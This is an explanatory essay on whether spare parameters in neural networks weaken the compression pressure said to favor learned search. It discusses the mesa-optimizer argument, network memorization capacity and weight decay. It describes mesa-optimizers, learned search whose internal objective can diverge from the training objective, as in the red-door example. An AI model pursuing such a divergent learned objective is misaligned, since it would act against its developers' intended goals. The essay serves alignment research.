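# Does Overparameterization Weaken the Pressure to Compress That Is Said to Favor Learned Search?

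## The argument that compression favors learned search, and the objection from spare parameters

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure finds these numbers, and AI safety researchers want to know what sort of program it tends to find. One of their concerns is search, meaning a computation that, when given a question, generates or narrows down candidate answers and selects among them by a criterion. A network that had learned to search would contain a criterion that could differ from the one its designers trained it to satisfy. A much-discussed argument from 2019 holds that training will tend to produce such networks, because search is a compact way to get good answers and training favors compact solutions. The objection is that modern networks have parameters to spare, so nothing forces training toward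 the compact solution.

### Two ways to give directions

A network that gives driving directions in Manhattan could take the current intersection and a destination as input and output the next turn. Training starts with random weights and a set of recorded rides. The training loss measures the average mismatch between the network's turns and the recorded ones. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. A fully connected network of N neurons has N² connection strengths and N thresholds (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning*), so a network of 10,000 neurons has about 100 million parameters.

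The loss depends only on the answers, and two networks can give the same turns by different methods. One network could store the right turn for every ordered pair of origin and destination. The Manhattan street graph in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) has 9,846 edges and 4,580 intersections, which form about 21 million such pairs. With eight possible headings, each answer takes 3 bits, so the whole table takes about 63 million bits, or 7.9 megabytes.

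Another network could store the map and work out the route on demand. If each street segment takes 13 bits for each end point, 3 for its heading and, say, 16 for its length, the map fits into about 55 kilobytes. The path-finding routine adds very little. The standard routine, Dijkstra's algorithm, keeps a list of intersections with the shortest distance found so far to each. It repeatedly takes the nearest intersection it has not yet processed and updates the distance to any neighbor that has a shorter route through it, until it reaches the destination. A variant called A* adds a lower bound on the remaining distance, such as the straight-line distance, so it looks first at intersections in the right direction.

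A solution's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated code. In the rough code used above, the table is about 140 times as long as the map plus the routine. The gap widens as the city grows, because the table grows with the square of the number of intersections and the map only in proportion to the number of streets. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) reports that for the road network of Western Europe, with 18 million intersections, Dijkstra's algorithm needs 0.4 gibibytes and a full table needs more than a petabyte, about three million times as much. The table is faster, however, answering in 0.06 microseconds where the search takes 2.2 seconds.

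Most practical methods lie somewhere between. One stores a set of map rectangles at each intersection, each marked with the first move toward any destination inside it. Each rectangle is a heuristic, meaning a stored rule that gives a good answer for a limited class of inputs without comparing candidates. (Writers on A* also use the word for the estimate that guides a search.) Another method, contraction hierarchies, works out shortcuts over the map in advance. It takes up about the same space as plain Dijkstra, 0.4 gibibytes, even though it does most of its work before the question comes and Dijkstra does all of its work afterward. Contraction hierarchies examines 280 intersections per question, while Dijkstra examines 9.3 million.

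### The argument of 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself runs an optimization or search process toward some objective. Whether a model qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, not its behavior. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without running any search. The danger arises because training scores only outputs. If every door in the training mazes is red, a model that looks for doors and a model that looks for red objects earn the same reward, and the difference shows only when the doors are blue.

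The paper goes through a number of features of tasks and training methods that could make mesa-optimizers more likely. The one at issue is compression. With "policy" meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation, the argument runs:

1. Some tasks call for a very complex policy.
2. Training procedures are generally biased toward learned algorithms of lower complexity.
3. A search procedure is a highly compressed form of the policy it carries out, because training has to encode only how to look for good actions, and not the actions themselves.
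4. So, other things being equal, training on such tasks will tend to produce search.

Premise 3 is strongest when situations differ in detail but share a structure. Chess and Go have far too many positions to list, yet one strategy, looking ahead through a tree of possible moves, works in all of them. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search adds nothing. A classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress.

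The paper's boldest example is training on a single maze. A list of turns through a long and complicated maze has a high description length, while a general maze-solver has a fairly low one because it receives the maze as input and doesn't have to store it. A training method that selected for short descriptions might therefore produce a program that solves all mazes after seeing only one. But the route would have to be long. If each junction offers two ways on, the list needs one bit per junction, so a 1,000-byte solver is shorter than the list only if the route has more than 8,000 junctions.

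Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for search that does not need compression at all. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the remaining possibilities, and let training have a budget of P bits. The environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a policy of its own. Producing a model that can itself do x bits of search costs f(x) out of the budget, and the rest goes into tuning stored behavior, spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

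(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. One more bit of search costs each situation f′(x)/N and gives it 1, so more search pays for as long as f′(x) is below N. The more varied the environment, the more search it pays to learn. They call this a toy model, and it is one, but a refutation of premise 2 would leave it standing.

The paper describes two opposing effects of network size. A larger model can represent a broader range of algorithms, so it is more likely to be able to implement one that searches. Size also sets a hard limit on how complex a function the model can represent, and a procedure that gets as much performance as possible from a limited model will end up with relatively compressed policies. A forum version by the same five people, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), separates the two effects. It lists limited capacity as one of three sources of simplicity bias, along with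 explicit penalties on the parameters and an implicit bias from the architecture.

The objection from spare parameters concerns the pressure to compress that comes from limited capacity. A network is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly, but the term means little unless we specify what the network has to fit. A network of a million 16-bit weights might be heavily overparameterized relative to a training set of a thousand Manhattan rides. It still could not store a list of the right turn for all 21 million pairs of places, because its weights hold 16 million bits and the list would need 63 million. If a network is overparameterized relative to everything it has to learn, limited capacity no longer pushes it to compress, though explicit penalties and architectural bias may still do so.

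The paper adds two remarks that later critics took up. The first is that a penalty on running time should work against mesa-optimizers, because it rewards doing the work in advance. The second is that evolution shapes brains through DNA, a narrow "information funnel" that favors compressible brain structure, whereas deep learning sets each weight directly, without such a funnel.

### Free parameters and the volume of weight space

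In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) supported premise 2 without assuming that parameters are scarce. He argued that a solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills more of the space of possible weight settings and training is more likely to find it. He took this to be the main reason overparameterized networks generalize at all.

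A crude count shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose a network has n weights, each with k distinguishable values, so that there are kⁿ possible settings. A solution that fixes m of the weights and leaves the others free occupies kⁿ⁻ᵐ of these settings, a fraction k⁻ᵐ of the total. With k = 10, a solution that fixes 1,000 weights occupies ten billion times as many settings as one that fixes 1,010. This ratio does not depend on n, because each spare weight multiplies both counts by k. On this picture, then, spare parameters do not weaken the pressure to compress.

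The picture makes several questionable assumptions. A weight connected to the working part of a network is seldom free, because changing it disturbs the output unless other weights cancel the effect. Gradient descent does not draw settings at random. The quantity m counts the weights an algorithm occupies in a particular architecture, and this number need not track the algorithm's length as a program. Dijkstra's algorithm is a short program partly because programming languages have loops, which the architecture may lack.

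Wentworth also defines search more broadly than most of his critics do. He counts a process as general-purpose search if it takes a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it, even if it doesn't produce complete plans and test them one by one. For example, a route-finder planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself with new end points to solve smaller problems, such as how to reach Sacramento or Portland. He expects training to find such a process where the environment varies enough and the architecture can express it, since a few general pieces take fewer parameters than many special ones.

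### Vendrov's objection

Wentworth's post was in part a reply to *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, which Ivan Vendrov (2022) had published two days earlier. Vendrov argued that the compression argument seems plausible because of the way people write programs. Programmers look for the shortest code that does the job because their own time costs more than the computer's. With no limit on computation, the shortest program is usually some kind of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it is far too slow to be practical.

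In gradient descent, by contrast, the architecture fixes the amount of computation in advance, and training adjusts the weights to get the best answers within that limit. Vendrov imagines at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Search would use part of this computation, and he sees little in gradient descent that would favor a short description strongly enough to make up for that. He grants that large networks have some bias toward simple functions (their test error often falls a second time as they grow past the size at which they can first fit the training data, an effect called double descent), but he doubts that this simplicity is the same as a short description.

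His objection applies to search, not to every goal-directed process. A thermostat, for example, compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without considering alternatives, and training might well produce elaborate versions of that. He also made an exception for domains with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as mazes generated afresh each time, where even a weak bias toward simplicity could be enough to favor search.

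His remaining point concerns evolution. Humans are the standard example of mesa-optimizers, produced by a process that selected for reproduction, but the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador puts the genome at about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, which is less than a gigabyte at 2 bits each, and the full wiring diagram at 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, since the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each and naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits. The diagram is roughly 600,000 times too large for the genome, which can therefore hold only rules for wiring.

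The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A complete table of which connects to which takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold up to 200 million, enough to store the table many times over, according to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. In Vendrov's view, most large networks have spare capacity as the worm's genome does, unlike the human genome.

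Researchers can create the bottleneck artificially. Shuvaev and colleagues alternated between training a network of about 600,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits and training a second network of about 2,000 weights to generate the first one's weights. The generated network scored 94% with no further training, against about 98% for one trained in the ordinary way, so a description 322 times smaller lost little accuracy. But the generated weights were not more general. A network that started from them learned to recognize pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than one trained from scratch. With a deeper network and color photographs, the early layers did transfer usefully to a new task.

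*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a later experiment, compares such generated weights with directly trained ones on a growing series of tasks. The generated weights kept a stable low rank throughout, which means that a few repeated patterns are enough to rebuild them. The directly trained weights became markedly less compressible in the modules for the most recently learned tasks. This only partly favors Vendrov, because on one of the two tasks the earlier and better-trained modules had settled to a fairly low rank without a bottleneck. Neither study involves a task that calls for search, so both are evidence about how far ordinary training compresses but not about what it compresses to.

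### What Vendrov conceded

Vendrov commented on Wentworth's post that it had moved him substantially toward expecting learned algorithms like A*, despite the computation they require. He was persuaded by the existence of general methods for producing guides to search. The best understood method is to drop some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide when searching the maze with its walls. A network that learned such a method could search efficiently in many settings without learning a new guide for each. Vendrov also accepted that the recursive structure of search favors it, but only in recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly, not in the transformers that then dominated the field.

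Vendrov still called the compression argument wrong for the machine learning of the time. He wrote that overparameterized networks generalize because gradient descent with weight decay (a rule that shrinks all weights toward zero at each step) finds weights with a small sum of squares, which is not the same as a short description. He could not make sense of the volume argument either, and asked why, if it were true, large language models are hard to shrink to a small fraction of their size. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, answered that he had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov replied that this would be a crux for him.

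In an earlier exchange with Vladimir Nesov in the comments on his own post, Vendrov offered a counterexample to the volume argument in which the model is a single square matrix of weights. Matrices that map different inputs to the same output are in a sense simpler than the rest, but a randomly chosen matrix is almost certainly not one of them, so the pull toward simplicity is negligible. The example is sound, but its model has no spare parameters, since every different matrix computes a different function. Wentworth's argument needs many weight settings to compute the same function or nearly the same one. Surplus parameters provide those settings, even though they also remove the pressure to compress that comes from limited capacity.

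### Three questions in one dispute

Counting parameters shows whether a network has any to spare, but this tests only the part of premise 2 that rests on limited capacity. A network that can just barely fit what it has to learn must compress, however it is trained. The Manhattan example exists as a real network, which clearly has spare parameters. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict the turns of taxi rides. The largest have 48 layers of width 1,600, or roughly 1.5 billion weights, while a full table of directions takes 63 million bits.

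Networks with such a surplus of parameters test the rest of premise 2, that penalties, the biases of architecture and optimizer, and the volume of weight space create pressure to compress. Vafa and colleagues thought that their networks had not recovered the street plan, because the map reconstructed from the outputs looked little like Manhattan and route planning broke down after detours. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then found a faithful map inside the network trained on random walks. They could read the taxi's present position from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and they traced the failures to interference between overlapping representations of different places. This network had found a compact solution even though it had room for a table. But in a network of the same size trained on slightly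 noisy shortest routes, the same test succeeded for only 17.1% of intersections, so the effect of any pressure to compress depended heavily on the training data.

Premise 3 and the step from it to the conclusion depend on whether the pressure to compress favors search in particular. Search must be more compact than its rivals, which include more than lookup tables, when each is encoded in a network's weights rather than in the text of a program. The taxi network doesn't fit either side's account well. Beckmann and colleagues found one mechanism that raises the score of moves that are legal at the present intersection, and another, a "goal compass", that raises the score of moves toward the destination. When they disabled the compass, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant goals. None of the mechanisms they describe lays out alternative routes and compares them. The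 network compressed the city into a map, but it chose its moves by something closer to a heuristic than to Dijkstra's algorithm.

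## How much a network can store, and when parameters are in surplus

Whether the taxi network could hold a full table of directions for Manhattan depends on how many bits training can store in each weight. A 16-bit weight could in principle hold 16 bits, but gradient descent stores far fewer. Researchers have measured how many, so we can tell which networks have parameters to spare.

### Fitting random labels

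The best-known evidence that networks have spare capacity comes from image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The networks had 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters, and each fitted more than 99% of the random labels. They scored about 10% on new pictures, which is chance. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training set just as well and scored 50% to 89% on new pictures, depending on the architecture.

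Nothing in a picture helps to predict a random label, so a network that fits the labels has to store them. Each label takes 3.3 bits, and the whole set takes about 166,000 bits. For a network of 1.65 million parameters, that is only a tenth of a bit per parameter, so the experiment shows that the network can store the labels but not how much more it could store. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, or roughly 10 million bits. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. Weight decay did not generally prevent the fit, although one CIFAR10 network failed to converge with it.

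Zhang and colleagues also proved that a much smaller network can, in principle, fit any labels. For n inputs, each a list of d numbers, the network first uses d weights to project every input to a different point on a line. Each of its n hidden units outputs zero below its own threshold and a steadily rising value above it. The thresholds are set so that one falls just below each projected input. The lowest input then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so one can choose the n output weights one after another to give each input any label. The projection weights, thresholds and output weights total 2n + d parameters. For CIFAR10 that is about 103,000, a sixteenth of the number in the highest-scoring network.

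Statisticians had usually attributed good performance on new data to limits on what a model could fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a model limited to simple functions should have had high training error on random labels, but these networks had almost none. So a limited capacity to memorize doesn't explain why they generalize from true labels.

### Bits per parameter

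Measuring the most a network can store requires data whose information content is known exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer drawn at random from fixed lists. Each biography holds about 47.6 bits, plus some for the name, regardless of how many words it uses. They trained transformers of 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies, then used the remaining errors to calculate the fewest bits a network would need to predict the facts that well.

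When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, storage peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and no network exceeded 2.3. The networks learned practically everything if the data required 1.8 bits per parameter or less. Facts about ten million people, for example, take about 516 million bits, so a network would need about 290 million parameters to learn practically all of them. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage reached about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Irrelevant text had the largest effect. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

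Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text) drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits per string. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the network's predictions. The network must have stored any bits this saved relative to 704 per string. The total stored rose with the number of strings until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network of 6.86 million parameters leveled off at 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings' worth. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

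Once a network is full, it can't memorize more random strings, but with real text it can use patterns that the texts share. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text, networks trained on small datasets memorized individual passages. As the dataset grew toward the network's capacity, predictions on new text got worse, and once it exceeded capacity they improved rapidly. They suggest that a network that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them. More text would have improved the predictions anyway, but that doesn't explain why they first got worse or why they started improving when the dataset exceeded capacity. This is fairly direct evidence that limited storage creates pressure to compress.

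Most measurements from 2026 are lower. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 on random binary sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. Their networks were still improving slowly when training ended, so the figure partly reflects how long they trained. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.00 for a small set of extra weights added to an existing language model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 for language models.

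A disagreement about how capacity grows with network size depends on which parameters one counts. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They argue that capacity grows much faster than in proportion to size, but they count only the parameters in the layers and leave out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every word in the vocabulary. Their largest dataset has 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or 700,000 bits, and the layers have 4,617 parameters. That would be about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit weight can hold. The embedding table has another 316,000 parameters, and including them gives 2.2 bits per parameter. Across their six largest datasets, this figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19, so the rule of about 2 bits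 per parameter holds if one counts all the parameters.

Basareh and colleagues also tested structured facts, such as relations that hold in both directions (if A is B's sibling, B is A's). Smaller networks could learn the same number of these facts, but only after careful tuning of the weight decay and learning-rate schedule. When only the learning rate and batch size were tuned, structured facts needed as large a network as random ones. Even a network short of capacity may therefore fail to use a regularity that would save space.

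At 2 bits per parameter, the taxi network's 1.5 billion weights could hold 3 billion bits, almost fifty times the size of the table of directions. At the lowest of these estimates, the network could still hold the table about twelve times over.

### Having room does not settle what a network does with it

Networks do not always memorize a dataset when they have the capacity to do so. Song and Ye tested this on division modulo a prime number, training on half of all possible questions and testing on the other half. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 questions, whose answers take about 43,000 bits to store. At 0.785 bits per parameter, about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize them. The smallest networks that mastered the task had slightly fewer parameters, so they had found something more compact than the list of answers. Somewhat larger networks had enough capacity to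 store the list, but still answered the test questions correctly as soon as they had fitted the training questions. Only networks well above that size consistently memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking.

Their explanation is that memorizing and generalizing run at different speeds, and memorizing speeds up more as the network grows. On random labels, the number of passes through the data needed to memorize it was about

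12 × e^(11.1 f)

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. A network that the data would half fill needs about 3,100 passes. One that it would fill to a tenth needs 37. The size at which memorizing became the faster process correlated with the size at which grokking set in, though with a consistent offset.

In this experiment, surplus parameters weakened the tendency to learn the general rule first, but only gradually. They did so by making memorization faster, not by making it possible. Modular division in small transformers is very different from route-finding, and Song and Ye measured when networks generalize, not whether they search. Still, the result counts against inferring from spare capacity alone that a network will store a table.

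### Language models have more text than they can store

The classic results concern networks with many more parameters than training examples. Language models have long had more training tokens than parameters. In 2022 a team at DeepMind compared models trained with equal computation and found that the number of training tokens should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had trained on about a quarter as much text. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter.

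Many developers have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Mixture-of-experts models complicate this ratio because they use only a small part of their parameters at a time, passing each token through a few of many parallel blocks of weights. The table compares them with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The figures come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025), and the ratios are calculated from them.

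| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* 7B | 9.0 billion | all | 22 trillion | 2,440 | 2,440 |
| *K2-Horizon* 32B | 34.8 billion | all | 22 trillion | 630 | 630 |
| *K2-Horizon* 36B-A4B | 37.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 590 | 4,700 |
| *K2-Horizon* 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 |
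| *DeepSeek-V4* Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| *Kimi K2* | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 |

For storage, the total number of parameters matters most. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than a dense model of the same total size, although it used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Measured by total parameters, the largest open models are back at or below the 2022 ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Kimi describes its later K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model of that size would need 56 trillion tokens to reach that ratio.

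Even so, none of the models in the table could store its training text. If a good language model leaves about 2 bits of each token unpredicted, which is a rough guess, Kimi K2 would have to memorize 31 trillion bits to store its text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for 3.6 trillion. The smallest model in the table falls short by a factor of more than a thousand. These estimates of the shortfall are somewhat too large, because token counts overstate the amount of independent information. For instance, about 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon data are synthetic, and some of these are rewrites of other text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network needed hardly any more capacity to store forty rewrites of each biography than to store one.

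Besides storage, language models can differ from the classic setting in how often they repeat data. Zhang's networks trained on the same pictures repeatedly until they made almost no errors on them. At that point many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the puzzle is why training ends at one that also works on new pictures. A language model that trains on each passage only once never reaches that point. Every batch is new, so the loss on the next batch, measured before the weights change, estimates the loss on new text in general. Memorizing a passage lowers later loss only if part of the passage appears again.

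Parts of the training data often repeat within a single pass. A famous fact may occur a million times in one pass through a web crawl, and a model will store it. A model can also memorize some things after one exposure. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a network of 57 million parameters that had already learned one set of random sequences could memorize some new 100-bit sequences after seeing them once. So training for a single pass does not prevent storage, but it favors storing things that recur.

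Repeated passes over scarce data bring back the older regime. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixed the total number of training tokens at 20 per active parameter and varied how many were distinct. Dense models tolerated about 8 repetitions with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models began to degrade at 4 repetitions and did worse than dense models at 32. The harm tracked their total parameter count, as one would expect if memorization caused it.

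At 512 repetitions, a dense model with 80 million parameters had 3 million distinct tokens to learn from, or about 26 parameters per token. Its training loss fell almost to zero while its predictions on new text got worse. However, capacity does not determine when this overfitting starts. When Jha and colleagues gave the models four times as much text, and so four times as many distinct tokens at each repetition rate, the pattern was much the same. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the harm from repetition. Stronger weight decay is another common response to scarce data.

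### One map and every map

All these comparisons are between the number of parameters and the amount of data. The argument for learned search, however, concerns the function the network has to learn, meaning the right answer to every question it might face. That function can be enormous even when the dataset drawn from it is small.

A table of next moves for a single fixed map with 1,000 places has one entry for each ordered pair of places, or 999,000 in all. At 3 bits per entry, as for Manhattan, the table could fit in 1.5 million parameters, fewer than Zhang's CIFAR10 network had. Limited storage therefore wouldn't push a network of any ordinary size to learn route-finding on this map.

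If the map is also part of the question, the network reads a list of roads along with the start and the destination. Just 20 places form 190 pairs, and a road may or may not connect each pair, so there are 2^190 possible maps, or about 1.6 × 10^57. Many of these differ only in how the places are numbered, but 20 places can be numbered in at most 2.4 × 10^18 ways, so at least 6 × 10^38 distinct maps remain. No table could cover them all, but Dijkstra's algorithm handles every one with the same few lines of code.

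A developer might nevertheless train on a fixed set of one million such questions. If each answer names one of 20 places, the answers take 4.3 million bits, and a network of 2 or 3 million parameters could store them all. That network has more parameters than it needs to store the dataset, but not enough to store the whole function. It could reach zero training error just by storing the answers, but a new random map would have less than one chance in 10^51 of matching a map in the training set. If training instead draws new maps every time, storing answers does not lower even the training loss. The same applies to any plan that relies on unlimited synthetic data, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI".

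A network given new maps does not necessarily have to learn to search, because heuristics can work imperfectly on a great many maps. Suppose each of the 190 possible roads exists with probability one half, and the network follows the rule "take the direct road if there is one, and otherwise the first road on the list". A direct road exists half the time. When it doesn't, the first road leads to a place with a direct road to the destination about half the time. The rule therefore gives a best possible move on about 75% of questions about new maps, without comparing any options.

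A slightly better rule is to look for a place that has roads to both the start and the destination. Each of the other 18 places qualifies with probability one quarter, so when there is no direct road, the rule fails only if none of the 18 qualifies, which has probability (3/4)^18, or 0.6%. Including the questions where there is a direct road, the rule answers 99.7% correctly. Checking 18 places against a condition is a very shallow search and nothing like Dijkstra's algorithm, but a network that used this rule would look almost perfect on this test. On maps with few roads and long routes, the same rule would fail most of the time.

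Real street maps also allow heuristics. Heading in the compass direction of the destination works in most parts of most cities but fails at rivers and dead ends, and adding a rule about bridges would fix some of those failures. Each new rule takes up some storage and covers fewer cases than the last. The spare-parameter objection therefore still applies when a lookup table is impossible, because a large network can keep adding rules as long as they lower the loss. Limited storage favors search over heuristics only when the rules needed for a given accuracy would take more storage than the network has available for them, which depends on the questions it gets as well as its size.

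Zhang and colleagues demonstrated surplus relative to the dataset, which shows that a network could memorize its training examples. To store the right answer to every possible input, it would need surplus relative to the function, which the taxi network has for Manhattan. A language model trained in a single pass over its data has neither kind. A trillion parameters at 2 bits each would still hold two billion rules of 1,000 bits, so no single skill needs to run out of room. But the rules for route-finding share that room with everything else the model learns from the text, and a wasteful set of them should raise the loss elsewhere.

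## Weight decay and what it penalizes

Limited storage pressures a network to compress. So does weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which applies however much storage the network has. Vendrov denied that weight decay favors short descriptions, but whether it does depends on what it penalizes.

### The update rule

Write w for the weights, L(w) for the training loss and α for the strength of the penalty. Training with a squared-weight penalty minimizes

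L(w) + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights).

The slope of the penalty with respect to any one weight is α times that weight. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore becomes

new w = (1 − ηα) × w − η × (gradient of L),

which is the form that D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues use in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023). With η = 0.1 and α = 0.001, each step takes off a ten-thousandth of every weight, so a weight that does nothing to lower the loss halves in about 7,000 steps. The shrinking starts at the first step, long before the network fits its data, so it does more than break ties between perfect solutions.

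Developers usually train language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. For example, if two weights both equal 1, their typical gradients are 10 and 0.1, and α is 0.01, then at each step the penalty shrinks the first weight by 0.001η and the second by roughly 0.1η, about a hundred times as much. AdamW, the version in common use, leaves the penalty out of the loss and shrinks the weights in a separate operation, called decoupled weight decay, so both weights shrink by 0.01η. In plain gradient descent the two methods are identical.

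AdamW does not exactly minimize the penalized loss. D'Angelo and colleagues approximate Adam with a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient. Under that rule, the loss can move a weight by at most η per step, while decay shrinks it by ηα times its size, so no weight can stay larger than 1/α. A weight that the loss always pushes in the same direction ends up at 1/α even if the push is weak, whereas under a true squared penalty it would settle at a size proportional to the push.

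Values of α from different optimizers are therefore hard to compare. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best value was 0.001 for a fully connected network under stochastic gradient descent and 5.0 for a transformer under AdamW. These values differ by a factor of 5,000, but the learning rates also differed, so the shrinkage per step differed by a factor of about 170.

### Low rank and few neurons

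Networks multiply weights together, and this changes what a squared penalty measures. Without that multiplication, the penalty would seem to favor spreading values across weights rather than simplicity, because one weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty and two weights of 1 add only 2.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so that only the product ab affects the output. Let the weight decay penalty be (a² + b²)/2. Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative, this penalty is at least |ab|, and it equals |ab| when the two weights have the same size. The smallest penalty for a given product is therefore its absolute value, not its square.

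The same holds for matrices. A matrix M stretches space along perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. M can be written as USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values and U and V only rotate or reflect. If two layers with matrices A and B have the product AB = M, one possible choice is A = U√S and B = √SVᵀ. Then ‖A‖², the sum of the squared entries of A, equals the sum of the singular values of M, and so does ‖B‖². Half the total penalty, (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2, therefore equals that sum too. No other choice of A and B gives a smaller penalty, because the sum of the singular values is the trace (the total of the diagonal entries) of UᵀABV. This trace is at most ‖A‖‖B‖, which is at most (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2.

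A squared penalty on M itself would be 25 whether its singular values were 3 and 4 or 5 and 0. The penalty on the two factors is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it favors the rank-one matrix. Low rank allows a shorter description. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but 20,000 numbers specify one of rank 10. The attention layers of a transformer contain pairs of factors like these, which multiply each other with nothing in between.

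With neurons between the layers, the penalty favors using few of them. If hidden neurons output zero for negative input and pass positive input on unchanged, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Among all such rescalings, the smallest penalty is again proportional to the product of the norms of the neuron's input and output weights, where a norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If we call this product the neuron's strength, the whole penalty is then α times the sum of the strengths, so each unit of strength adds the same amount all the way down to zero. If the last bit of a neuron's strength lowers the loss by less than α per unit, the penalty removes the neuron entirely. Under a penalty on squared strength, that last bit would add almost nothing to the penalty, and every slightly useful neuron would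 survive.

However, two neurons that respond to the same direction in the input incur the same total penalty as they would if merged into one, so the penalty limits the number of different directions, not strictly the number of neurons. Jacot (2025) notes in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that in deep fully connected networks, a limit on squared weights also acts as a limit on a kind of rank, at least to a first approximation.

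### A network that learns to add on a clock

The most closely studied example of weight decay at work is a network trained on modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a one-layer transformer two numbers from 0 to 112 and trained it to predict the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training set had 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. They used AdamW with a weight decay coefficient of α = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, and trained for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set.

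The network has about 227,000 parameters. Each answer takes 6.8 bits, so the training answers take 26,000 bits and the table of all answers takes 87,000. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in small transformers, this network could store the full table twice. It is overparameterized relative to both the dataset and the function, so limited storage can't explain why it stopped memorizing.

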